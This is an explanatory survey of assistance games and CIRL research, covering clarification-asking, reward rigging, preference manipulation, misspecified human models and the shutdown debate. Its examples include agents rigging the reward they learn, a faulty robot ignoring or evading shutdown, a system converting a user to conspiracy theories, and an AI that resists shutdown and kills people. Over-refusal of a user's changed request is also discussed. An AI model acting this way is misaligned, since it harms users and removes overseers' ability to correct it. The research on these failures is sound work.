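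AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. Its neural network estimates the probability of each type of block at each location and predicts the human's next action. During training, a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible courses of action. With the same simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27 percent of the house. The human's building actions fell from 200 to 158, and the pair finished about 80 percent of the house, up from 71 percent when the human worked alone.

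Laidlaw and colleagues also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models. One learned to predict what human builders do, and the other received further training to imitate an expert helper. With a more realistic simulated human, these assistants built 2 to 3 percent of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26 percent. The comparison didn't include an assistant trained on human ratings, a method the researchers thought would be hard to apply to this game.

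They then tested AssistanceZero with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone and with three different helpers. Participants rated the helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and an expert human at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. This was a small study of one game, but it showed that an assistant with explicit uncertainty about its goal can learn from real people. It couldn't show whether such an assistant would ask for information.

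An earlier assistant, from *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), also raised people's scores by learning from them during a task. But in 12 percent of episodes, it misidentified which object the person wanted and collected the wrong one throughout.

### Do language models ask?

Language models can ask questions at any time, but the evidence suggests that many of them ask too little. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", since different actresses played her in different films. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones, but when told to answer the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5 percent of the ambiguous ones.

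The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Many of the models called clear questions ambiguous too, so some of their apparent skill came from overusing the label. The answering task also encouraged them to answer. Su and Cardie tested older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their figures may not apply to the best current ones.

Other tests had similar results. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews one benchmark in which ten language models asked too few clarifying questions, especially later in a conversation. In another, when agents lacked information they needed to use a software tool, they tended to make it up instead of asking for it.

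People don't always ask either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) looked at conversations in which one person tells another what to build with blocks. The human builders rarely asked about ambiguous wording. One builder acted on "the same thing" without checking what it meant, then discovered that a lot of work had to be mirrored. A language model given the same instruction responded with a question about which way to mirror the blocks.

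*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds an assistance game on top of ordinary language models. Its system, REVOIR, uses a language model to list several things the user might mean and rate how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's possible answers to a question and estimates how much better its response would be with those answers. It asks the question only if this value, minus a penalty for the exchange, is higher than the value of acting immediately.

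The tests of REVOIR used household tasks in which a simulated user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. When REVOIR could draw on examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 58.8 percent of the preferences of users like those in the examples and 56.0 percent for new users. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions.

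REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked, by about 6 percentage points. Extra answers shouldn't make an assistant worse at its job, so REVOIR's lead seems to come from the examples, which gave it a better idea of what people usually want. Without them, REVOIR only matched the other assistant, while asking about one-eleventh as many questions.

In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty. With GPT-5.4-mini, when the assistant had only one chance to answer, those methods were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Some of the uncertainty they removed did not affect the answer. When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions, because answering straight away could also reveal what the user meant.

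Ordinary reasoning models didn't weigh questions this way. With more reasoning effort, they generally asked fewer questions, apparently because they used the extra effort to write a better answer to their first interpretation. All these results come from simulated users. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it may stop asking too early.

The systems differ in whether they explicitly represent uncertainty about what the user wants:

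| System | Explicit uncertainty about the goal? | Can it ask? |
|---|---|---|
| AssistanceZero | Yes, about the block at each location | No |
| PPO assistant in Minecraft | No | No |
| Imitation-trained Minecraft assistants | No | No |
| REVOIR | Yes, over a short list of possible intentions | Yes |
| Ordinary language models in these tests | No | Yes |

An ordinary language model may represent some of this uncertainty, since it can often recognise an ambiguous question. But it has no separate set of probabilities that determines when it asks for clarification. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in an assistance game, in which one model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the assistant completed it. They expect this training to reward clarifying questions but have not tested it.

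### When a question changes the answer

Rob's proposal takes up Alice's time, and Neth notes that it might also change her preferences. Alice might be happy with a cheap room until Rob describes the expensive hotel's rooftop pool. If she then approves the booking, her answer is honest and accurate, but Rob helped create the preference she is reporting.

Good's theorem doesn't cover this case, because the proposal may make the expensive hotel worth more to Alice and the cheap one worth less. Neth sets the problem aside but warns that Rob could have an incentive to make Alice's preferences easier to satisfy.

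### Learning that the learner can steer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while already trying to maximise it. Such an agent needs a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible reward functions based on everything it has done and observed. If the agent's actions affect the rule's outcome, the agent may be able to steer itself towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

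They define two properties that a good rule should have. A rule is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. It is *unriggable* if the agent can't change the reward function it will end up with on average. In symbols, let R̄(h) be the average of the possible reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The rule is unriggable if

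Σ P(h | π) × R̄(h)

is the same for every policy π the agent could follow. Every uninfluenceable rule is unriggable, but the reverse isn't always true.

In their example, a child is choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. Success as a banker is worth 10 if banking is the right career, and success as a doctor is worth 1 if medicine is. The child asks one parent, and the answer settles which career is right. What this amounts to depends on what the parents would say:

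- If the parents certainly agree, and are equally likely to favour either career, asking reveals a fact that the child can't affect. The rule is uninfluenceable.
- If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the child can't expect to make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask. The rule is unriggable. But if the parents happen to disagree, the choice of parent still determines the career, so the rule is influenceable.
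- If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing a parent. The rule is riggable.

Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a version of this problem in a small grid, where every step reduced the reward by 0.1. In one case, both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent avoided them and went straight for the banker's money. Until it asked, its rule treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it calculated the money's value as 10/2 − 0.1 = 4.9. Asking would have left it with less than 1. Judged by the mother's answer, which the researchers took as the true standard, the agent received −0.1, when it could have received 0.9 by going straight for the doctor's stethoscope.

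In another case, the mother would have said "banker" and the father "doctor". The agent walked to the mother for an answer it could already predict, then went back for the money. It earned 9.5, but would have earned 9.9 by going directly. Frequent questions are therefore weak evidence that an agent values learning, since this agent asked only to get the answer it preferred.

Even an unriggable rule can go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. If it can swap the two rewards before the toss, it will do so and then lose on purpose, because losing is easier than winning. Both reward functions are still equally likely, so the rule counts as unriggable.

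Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on what people would have said if the agent hadn't interfered. They imagine telling an agent to maximise whatever reward function somebody will write down and put in an envelope in an hour. The agent could write the function itself. It would gain nothing by doing this if it were instead told to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on.

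This solution makes the learning process harder to correct later. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid rigging, designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including exactly what counts as asking someone.

### Why a fixed θ prevents this

Standard CIRL avoids these problems because θ is fixed before the robot acts, so the human's answers are evidence about θ and don't determine it. The robot's expected posterior therefore equals its prior, whichever question it asks.

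A CIRL robot in the child's position wouldn't gain by avoiding its parents if it knew they would both say "doctor". If their answers are good evidence about the right career, knowing what they would say is good evidence too, and the robot would already have taken it into account. Leading questions wouldn't help it either, because if it knew that anyone would say "yes" to its wording, it would learn nothing about θ from the answer.

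Suppose a user is equally likely to want either of two tasks. The robot is good at the first and bad at the second, so doing the task she wants is worth 10 if it's the first and 1 if it's the second. Doing the task she doesn't want is worth 0. The robot can either ask her which task she wants or persuade her to want the first. Both are free and always work.

If the robot asks, it earns (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 on average. If it persuades her and θ is fixed at the start, it earns 10 only in the half of cases where she already wanted the first task. That averages 5, so the robot should ask. But if the robot's reward depends on what she wants when the work is finished, persuasion earns 10 every time, and the robot has no reason to ask what she wanted originally.

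Both versions of the robot maximise expected utility and update by conditionalization, so they lack the faults that make agents averse to information. The problem arises instead because the robot's actions can change the preferences that determine its reward.

### When preferences can be influenced

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), including two of CIRL's originators, Russell and Anca Dragan, studied what happens when θ is not fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes decision problems in which an agent's actions can change a person's reward function as well as the world. The designer then has to choose which of the person's reward functions the agent should serve.

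In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He doesn't want to see them, so the first exposure is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later exposure is worth +100 by his new preferences. If the system scores each step by what Bob wants at the time, three exposures are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so its best policy over three or more steps is to expose him every time.

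The obvious remedy is to judge everything by Bob's original preferences, the nearest equivalent to CIRL's fixed θ. This works if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but if he already likes them, the system will keep showing them to him and will try to revive his interest if he loses it. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

Serving someone's original preferences also changes how an agent treats later instructions. In another of their examples, Alice asks an assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant that serves her original preferences has a strong incentive to learn them exactly. But it would treat her new request only as evidence about what she used to want, and might refuse it even if she has sincerely changed her mind.

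Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably help. It would stop the system from converting Bob, because the benefits take several steps to arrive. But a system that looks only one step ahead may show people clickbait, which gets an immediate response but damages their trust later. Banning all influence would be too strict, since people use educational software and therapy chatbots partly because they want to change.

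Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose which preferences count and find that each either encourages influence people might object to or makes the system too cautious. Their most careful proposal allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. Learning which preferences he has couldn't change what the system does, so under this rule it would have no reason to ask him.

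## What if the agent's model of people is wrong?

A robot uses its own probabilities to decide whether a question is worth asking, and those probabilities depend on its model of how people behave. If the model is wrong, the robot can judge useful evidence to be worthless. This can happen even if the robot is perfectly rational, asking takes no time or resources, and θ never changes.

Researchers call it misspecification when a robot's prior, reward formula or account of human behaviour is wrong. Human error alone isn't misspecification, because a robot that knows what mistakes its user tends to make can allow for them.

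### How useful evidence can look worthless

Suppose the coffee-or-tea robot assumes its user answers at random. Any answer would leave it 70 percent sure she wants coffee, so it calculates the value of asking as 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 and never asks. If her answers are right 90 percent of the time, the robot gets 20 fewer drinks right per 100 mornings than it would by asking. It won't discover its mistake on its own, because it never observes its reward and would treat any answer she volunteered as noise.

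A robot can also misread people and still want to ask them questions. Suppose it believes she says the opposite of what she means 90 percent of the time. It then values asking at 0.2, just as it would if it trusted her, and makes whichever drink she didn't name. If her answers are actually right 90 percent of the time, she gets the right drink on 10 mornings out of 100, compared with 70 if the robot hadn't asked.

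In both cases the robot misreads how her behaviour reflects her preferences. It can also go wrong before she says anything, by giving her true preferences a probability of zero. Suppose she wants cocoa, but the designers thought only of coffee and tea. Conditionalization can't raise a probability of zero, so nothing she says will convince the robot that she wants cocoa.

Even a small prior would have been enough. Suppose the robot starts with a 1 percent probability that she wants cocoa. It thinks she'll ask for cocoa 90 percent of the time if she wants it and 5 percent of the time if she doesn't. Each request multiplies the odds by 18, so the probability rises to about 15 percent after one request, 77 percent after two and 98 percent after three. A robot that started at zero would have to explain all three requests as slips.

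In a comment on Freedman and Gleave's online essay *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Gleave imagines an AI that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream. If she asks for chocolate, the AI may conclude that she is biased against admitting her plain tastes.

### Obedience and performance

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how a wrong model of the human affects a robot that receives orders. At every step, the human orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. Each action has features, such as a hotel's price and its distance from the station. The robot uses her orders to estimate θ, the set of weights she gives to these features.

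If the robot's model is right, it should act on the mean of its posterior for θ. Milli and colleagues prove that, in every round, this does at least as well on average as always obeying. Much as in Good's theorem, this is because obeying is always one of the robot's options. The best robot always obeys a perfectly rational human, but it can do better than a less rational human's orders by sometimes disobeying them. The less rational she is, the more the robot can eventually gain from disobeying, though it also learns more slowly from her orders.

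Milli and colleagues then ran simulations in which the robot's list of features was wrong. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they would have been with the right list, but their advantage over a robot that always obeyed still eventually reached its maximum. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed.

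A hotel example shows why missing features cause disobedience. Alice orders the middle one of three hotels because it is quiet. The robot considers only price and distance, which both rise in equal steps from the first hotel to the third. Whatever weights it gives them, the first or third hotel scores at least as well as the middle one. The robot therefore treats her order as a mistake and may book a different hotel.

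Designers can make a robot more obedient at first by having it ignore its prior and choose the θ that makes the human's orders most probable. Milli and colleagues prove that if the human is noisily rational and the designers allow large enough weights, such a robot follows her first order whenever some θ would make that order the best choice. No other robot that acts on an estimate of θ is more likely to follow that order.

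Such a robot also acts the same way if it misjudges how error-prone the person is, because the mistake scales all its estimated weights by the same factor. A robot that uses its prior lacks this protection, and may rely too little on her orders if it thinks she is more error-prone than she is.

Milli and colleagues use these results to design a test. The robot obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in their simulations. It also estimates θ from each order separately and checks whether it would have followed that order. A robot with the right features would have followed nearly all of them. If the check fails too often, the robot concludes that it is missing features and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this test improved the performance of robots with missing features and didn't harm the others in the long run.

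### One wrong sign

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) adapts this model to include a programming error that the robot doesn't know about. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its operators.

In Carey's game, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and recommends an action, but the robot decides. There is a 10 percent chance that the robot's reward formula contains a sign error, in which case it values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

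The faulty robot always takes the risky action, whatever the human recommends. Under its formula, recommending the safe action would be a mistake for either value of θ, so it learns nothing about θ from her recommendation. It would place no value on her advice, even though she could save it from a loss of 50.

If she always recommends the action that is best for her, the average payoff is:

| Case | Probability | Payoff | Contribution |
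|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0, with either formula | 50% | 2 | 1.00 |
| θ = 1, correct formula | 45% | 1 | 0.45 |
| θ = 1, faulty formula | 5% | −50 | −2.50 |
| Total | 100% | | −1.05 |

Without the error, the average would be 1.5. Carey's numbers are invented, so they illustrate how much damage one error can do but aren't evidence of how often such errors happen. With these payoffs, the human would be better off without the robot if the chance of the error were more than about 6 percent.

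Carey then lets the human tell the robot to shut down after it has chosen the risky action but before it has done any harm. Shutting down is worth 0. The faulty robot expects at least 2 from continuing, so it ignores her. It still loses 50 in 5 percent of cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average.

Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown orders solves this. The human can always recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot chooses the risky one. She gets 1 from a correctly programmed robot and 0 from a faulty one, so the average is 0.9. She can raise the average to 1.45 by letting the robot take the risky action when θ is 0.

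The override stops working if the robot can reach the risky outcome without passing through the point where the human can shut it down. The faulty robot will take this route because it thinks she might order a shutdown by mistake. The loss of 50 again occurs in 5 percent of cases, and no strategy gives the human a positive average payoff.

Carey considers two ways to remove the robot's reason to avoid the button. One is to give it a large reward for shutting down, but then even a correctly programmed robot shuts itself down and achieves nothing. The other is to give it the same reward for shutting down as it would expect from continuing. This works if avoiding the button has a small drawback, but fails if it has a small benefit, such as letting the robot use the button's parts for something else.

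These games don't contradict the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot has the right model. Carey objects that a shutdown button is for emergencies in which other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the prior and reward formula being right. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly and that the robot has no reason to remove. He thinks describing such a system within CIRL is quite feasible.

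Carey also gives a case where the test from Milli and colleagues fails. Suppose the human orders the better of two actions every round, but the robot's software treats both as the same action and performs the worse one whenever the robot chooses that action itself. The robot passes the test because it predicts her orders perfectly. It then stops obeying and performs the worse action every time. If the better action was shutting down, she can no longer switch it off. The test can detect missing features only if the robot correctly recognises her orders.

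### When the designer's model is wrong

The guarantee can also fail when the robot understands its situation correctly, if its designers relied on a theorem about a different situation. Freedman and Gleave examine how the off-switch result changes when the game lasts many rounds, the human makes mistakes and answering questions takes up her time.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions. It proposes one, and the human tells it to switch off. The robot would have no reason to refuse if the game had only one round, but with 99 rounds left, the other action might still benefit the human, so the robot stays on and proposes that action next.

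*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* suggests giving the human a third answer, "wait", for when she dislikes the robot's proposed action but would like the other one. If she tells the robot to switch off instead, it can infer that neither action is good, so it has no reason to stay on.

Human error is harder to fix because people struggle to judge long plans. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking people about one small, simple step at a time. A reader objects in the comments that approving small steps isn't safe if people can't foresee their consequences. For example, someone who approved individual bits sent over the internet would have little idea what they were for.

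Freedman and Gleave point out that the disobedient robots in their examples usually wait or act cautiously, and are unlikely to do what the human has just rejected, so they suggest studying degrees of corrigibility. The distinction is reasonable, but Carey's faulty robot doesn't wait. The same reader argues that a wrong model is a bigger problem than an irrational human, since a robot that knew exactly how the human was irrational would mostly be fine.

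In response to Carey's critique, Gleave says that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. He adds that, as far as he knows, CIRL's creators never claimed that it solves corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. But a system that people rely on to correct mistakes should keep working when some of its parts are wrong.

### Why more observation may not help

A robot can't necessarily correct a wrong model of people by observing them for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

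Suppose a user always wants the same drink and says "coffee" on 90 mornings out of 100. She may want coffee and usually ask for what she wants, or want tea and usually ask for coffee. Both explanations predict the same answers, so the robot can't learn which is right, however many mornings it observes. It has to assume from the start that people usually ask for what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns her preferences into behaviour and includes her biases. They assume that the robot knows what she would do in every situation. Even then, any reward function can explain her behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores R and does exactly what she does.

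Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. Some absurd explanations come out as very simple, including:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- Whatever she does is exactly what she wants.
- She wants the opposite of whatever she does and always chooses the worst action.

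Each absurd explanation requires only a short addition to a description of her behaviour. A realistic explanation probably needs more information because it has to describe her biases in detail. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann discuss experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic model would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, but they don't prove it.

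They do prove that reversing both the planner and the reward function gives an explanation of about the same complexity. So even if simplicity favoured a realistic account of someone's preferences, it couldn't rule out the exact opposite.

People understand one another despite this, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. A robot needs similar assumptions, which it can't get from observation alone. Asking people about their mistakes doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the robot has to decide how to interpret their answers. The result is more an objection to the idea that a CIRL robot could work out human psychology entirely for itself than to CIRL, which requires designers to provide a model of the human.

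### How wrong can the model be?

If some error is unavoidable, designers need to know which errors are harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) identify the harmless errors for the three most common models of human behaviour. They assume unlimited data and use two standards of success. The weaker standard requires the robot to learn a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger requires the learned function to rank all policies in the same order as the true one.

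| Model of the human | Errors tolerated under the weaker standard | Errors tolerated under the stronger standard |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | The standard fails even if the model is right |
| Noisily rational | Any other pattern in which she sometimes takes every action but takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong level of noise |
| Balances reward against keeping her behaviour random | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

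The noisily rational model is therefore fairly robust if the robot only needs to find the best policy. But none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of the effects of the human's actions. This is worrying because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

Skalse and Abate note that their standards require an exact match, so a slightly wrong discount factor might do little harm. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures the size of the errors and finds that even very mild misspecification can make the inferred reward function badly wrong.

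Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They agree that small biases, if chosen to do harm, can cause arbitrarily large errors. But they also find conditions under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, so that improving the human model is sure to help.

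Skalse and Abate object that one of these conditions is hard to interpret and that another, that a single reward function fits best, rarely holds in practice. They also criticise the measure of error. A robot that values an action at −0.01 when it is worth 0.01 makes a numerically small mistake but will avoid something it should do. Hong and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason to improve models of people, but it does not guarantee that a nearly correct model is safe.

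Experiments also suggest that a wrong model of people's mistakes can do more harm than the mistakes themselves. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared robots that knew how a simulated person was irrational with robots that always assumed she was noisily rational. The wrong assumption did much more damage than changing the kind of irrationality did. For example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead may choose a nearby reward because she hasn't noticed a better one further away. A robot that assumes she considered both will conclude that she doesn't much prefer the distant one.

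All these results concern inverse reinforcement learning, in which the robot only observes. In CIRL, a person can notice that the robot has misunderstood her and try to teach it, but this helps only if the robot's model lets it recognise her actions as teaching.

### The price of a broader model

CIRL's proponents can respond by making the robot less certain of its model. The cocoa example shows that assigning even a small probability to an unlikely preference can be enough, and in simulations by Milli and colleagues, giving the robot too many features worked better than giving it too few. But designers still have to include the right possibility, or a model flexible enough to represent it.

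Uncertainty about how people behave can also make it useful to ask them questions. Suppose a robot is 70 percent sure that its user wants coffee rather than tea. It thinks there is a 40 percent chance that her answers are 90 percent reliable and a 60 percent chance that they are coin flips. Their average reliability is 66 percent, so one answer can't change what the robot does. But if it asks twice and she says "tea" both times, it should switch to tea, because two matching answers also suggest that she is reliable. Being able to ask twice is worth about 0.034, the increase in the robot's chance of choosing the right drink. If the robot were certain that her answers were coin flips, it would gain nothing by asking, however many times it asked.

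Designers can also improve the human model by adding known biases or learning people's errors from data. Armstrong and Mindermann mention one promising method that starts with a model of people as noisily rational and adjusts it to fit their systematic mistakes. This can work only if designers also make some assumption about people's preferences or planning that the data can't supply.

In a reply to comments on the essay, one of its authors argues that designers can't eliminate errors in the agent's model of people unless they can fully simulate human minds. The author prefers systems that tolerate such errors, perhaps by keeping several possible models of the human.

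Considering more possibilities requires more computation. If the robot combines 1,000 possible sets of preferences with 1,000 models of human error, it must compare a million hypotheses. Carey argues that a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far too much to calculate exactly. Designers would have to use approximations, which could introduce new errors.

Extra doubt can also make a robot less useful, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in the off-switch game. Suppose a record of past orders makes the robot 95 percent sure that its user wants coffee, and her answers are 90 percent reliable. The robot should make coffee without asking. If its designers limit its confidence to 70 percent, it will ask and make whatever she names. When the record is accurate, asking lowers the number of correct drinks from 95 to 90 per 100 mornings and takes up her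 time.

But the record might be useless, perhaps because it belongs to someone else. Suppose she is then equally likely to want either drink. The confident robot would be right on only 50 mornings, while the doubtful one would still be right on 90. If we ignore the time spent on questions, the extra doubt is worthwhile when the record has more than a 5/45 chance, or about 11 percent, of being useless.

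A robot with calibrated uncertainty would make this adjustment without an artificial limit. A calibrated robot is right about 90 percent of the time when it is 90 percent sure. If it thought there was an 11 percent chance that the record was useless, its confidence in coffee would fall to 90 percent, the point at which her answer becomes worth following. But to be calibrated, the robot needs a good estimate of how likely its model is to be wrong, and a faulty model may not provide one.

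## Does the wish to learn from humans run out?

Even a robot with an accurate model of people may run out of things to learn from them. Once it is sure that its user wants coffee, asking again can't improve the drink it makes. A fully updated agent has learned all it can from the available evidence and expects to learn nothing more, so it has no reason to keep learning from people and may have no reason to let them switch it off. MIRI's critique of Russell's programme, known as the problem of fully updated deference, starts from this point.

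### How much there is to gain

Suppose a robot could find out θ exactly before acting. It could then take the best action for whatever θ turned out to be. The expected gain over choosing now is the value of perfect information:

Σ p(θ) × maxₐ U(a, θ) − maxₐ EU(a)

No evidence about θ can be worth more than perfect information, and every useful answer lowers, on average, the most that later evidence can be worth. When the coffee-or-tea robot is 70 percent sure of coffee, perfect information is worth 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and an answer that is 90 percent reliable is worth 0.2. After that answer, everything else the robot might learn is worth at most 0.1 on average.

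Good's theorem implies that the value of free evidence can fall to zero but not below. A fully updated robot therefore has no reason to avoid listening to its user, but it won't give up anything to do so.

The incentive to defer also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain of the action's value. If the human is perfectly rational and the robot's belief about that value has a mean of 1, the gain from deferring is about 0.083 when the standard deviation is 1, about 0.004 when it is 0.5, and about 0.000002 when it is 0.25. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that once a robot knows the action's value, it is indifferent between proposing the action and simply doing it.

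### Why the agent might refuse to shut down

MIRI's argument concerns an agent that is still uncertain about what its users want. Suppose an AI agent thinks its users have one of three goals, all equally likely, and that serving one does nothing for the others. The scores below, which run from 0 to 1, are invented for illustration.

| What the agent does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Picks one goal and pursues it | 0.33 |
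| Pursues a compromise between all three | 0.5 |
| Lets people switch it off and pursue their goal themselves | 0.7 |
| Stays on, learns which goal is right, then pursues it | 0.95 |

People are less capable than the agent, but they know what they want. The agent would shut down rather than guess or compromise.

Scott Alexander explains this case for deference in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). In his example, an AI starts making blue paperclips and a programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI concludes that people don't want blue paperclips, but it can't tell whether they want red paperclips or yellow staples. Letting people take over may be better than guessing, and more so when there are more possibilities. With a million equally likely goals that have nothing in common, a guess would have a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so almost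 any human effort would do better.

But MIRI points out that the agent can also prevent the shutdown, learn which goal is right and then act alone. In the table, this strategy raises the score from 0.7 to 0.95.

The agent that resists shutdown highly values learning. If it stayed on without learning, the best it could do would be the compromise, so learning is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 to it. Alexander illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It asks people what the colour is, hears "red", kills everyone and makes red paperclips. The AI valued learning about human preferences from humans, but it didn't defer to them.

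### Acting now on what it will learn later

MIRI argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would stop cooperating even before it had finished learning. It doesn't know which of the three goals the evidence will favour, but it can work out that it will prefer acting alone to shutting down in every case.

An agent that updates by conditionalization can't expect its opinions to move in a particular direction, because its present probabilities are the average of the ones it expects to have later. If it is certain that it will eventually judge resistance to have been right, it must already judge that resistance is right. As Yudkowsky says in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, the agent can foresee that judgment and will defend itself now.

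So the agent's foresight removes its reason to defer, and it treats the off switch as it would if it had already finished learning. It still has a reason to learn, because it has to find out which goal to pursue.

This depends on the agent being more capable than people and able to block the switch. If it expected to score only 0.6 after learning everything it could, it would let people take over.

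The table may understate what people would achieve after a shutdown, since they would probably repair the agent and start it again. If the agent expected the repaired version to score 0.97, it should accept the shutdown. But an agent certain that its prior and its model of people are right would see nothing to repair, so it would expect the restart to cause little more than a delay.

### What a shutdown order tells the agent

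Russell replied to MIRI that staying on to observe is itself an action, so the off-switch argument applies to it too. He argued that the robot should say it wants to keep observing and let people decide, unless it is already certain what they will decide. They might have a good reason to refuse, such as the robot using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Russell saw no reason for anyone to mind if its observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

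In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes the related point that a request to shut down is evidence. He compares the agent to his dog, which likes to eat things it finds on walks but prefers to drop them when he asks. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. The request should make the agent think continuing is more likely to be catastrophic, and the agent may then want to shut down. Thorstad considers this the lesson of CIRL.

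How much the request matters depends on what the agent believed before receiving it. Suppose the agent in the table also considers a fourth possibility, in which people want something else entirely and anything the agent does scores 0. People working alone would still score 0.7. They order a shutdown 90 percent of the time if the fourth possibility is true and 10 percent of the time if it isn't.

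| Probability of the fourth possibility before the order | Probability after the order | Score for continuing | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 0.64 | Shuts down |
| 1% | 8% | 0.87 | Continues |
| 0% | 0% | 0.95 | Continues |

Even the agent that starts at 5 percent could stay on just long enough to check whether the fourth possibility is true, and shut down if it is. If checking is harmless and always gives the right answer, this plan is worth 0.68 × 0.95 + 0.32 × 0.7 ≈ 0.87, more than the 0.7 the agent expects from shutting down immediately.

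Russell would have the agent ask for permission to check. That works if people always decide correctly, but this requires them to predict what the agent will find and what it will do next, which is much harder than judging a hotel booking. If the agent thinks they may wrongly refuse, it could have a reason to check without permission. Thorstad's argument therefore works best for agents that still have serious doubts. A fully updated agent expects to learn nothing new from a shutdown order.

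Such an agent may still shut down for other reasons. *Human Control* (2023) includes a proof about a CIRL agent that knows its user's values. It shuts down whenever it is certain that an attentive human would ask it to, provided that:

- it controls whether it shuts down;
- the human never asks for a shutdown when continuing would be better;
- it knows everything the human has observed.

This agent shuts down because it can predict the request and knows it would be right. It would learn nothing from hearing the request.

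### Does it matter if the agent is right?

Some defenders of CIRL think a fully updated agent should ignore a mistaken shutdown order. Suppose one of the three goals in the table is what people want, and the agent interprets its evidence correctly. Then people will get 0.95 if it stays on and 0.7 if it shuts down, so the order is a mistake. Similarly, parents who care about their toddler wouldn't grant his wish if he shouted that he wanted them dead.

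On this view, a machine with a fixed goal is dangerous only because its designers will probably choose the wrong goal. An agent that spends long enough learning should end up with the right one, and it has good reason to be patient. If it expects to act for a billion years, a thousand years of study uses a millionth of that time, so the study is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling what the agent achieves. The wish to learn might therefore run out only after a very long time.

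These defenders conclude that the real problem is a wrong prior or a wrong model of people. Russell similarly objects that MIRI's example requires a prior that rules out everything except paperclips in three colours. Alexander declines to judge the debate, but he thinks the deciding question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

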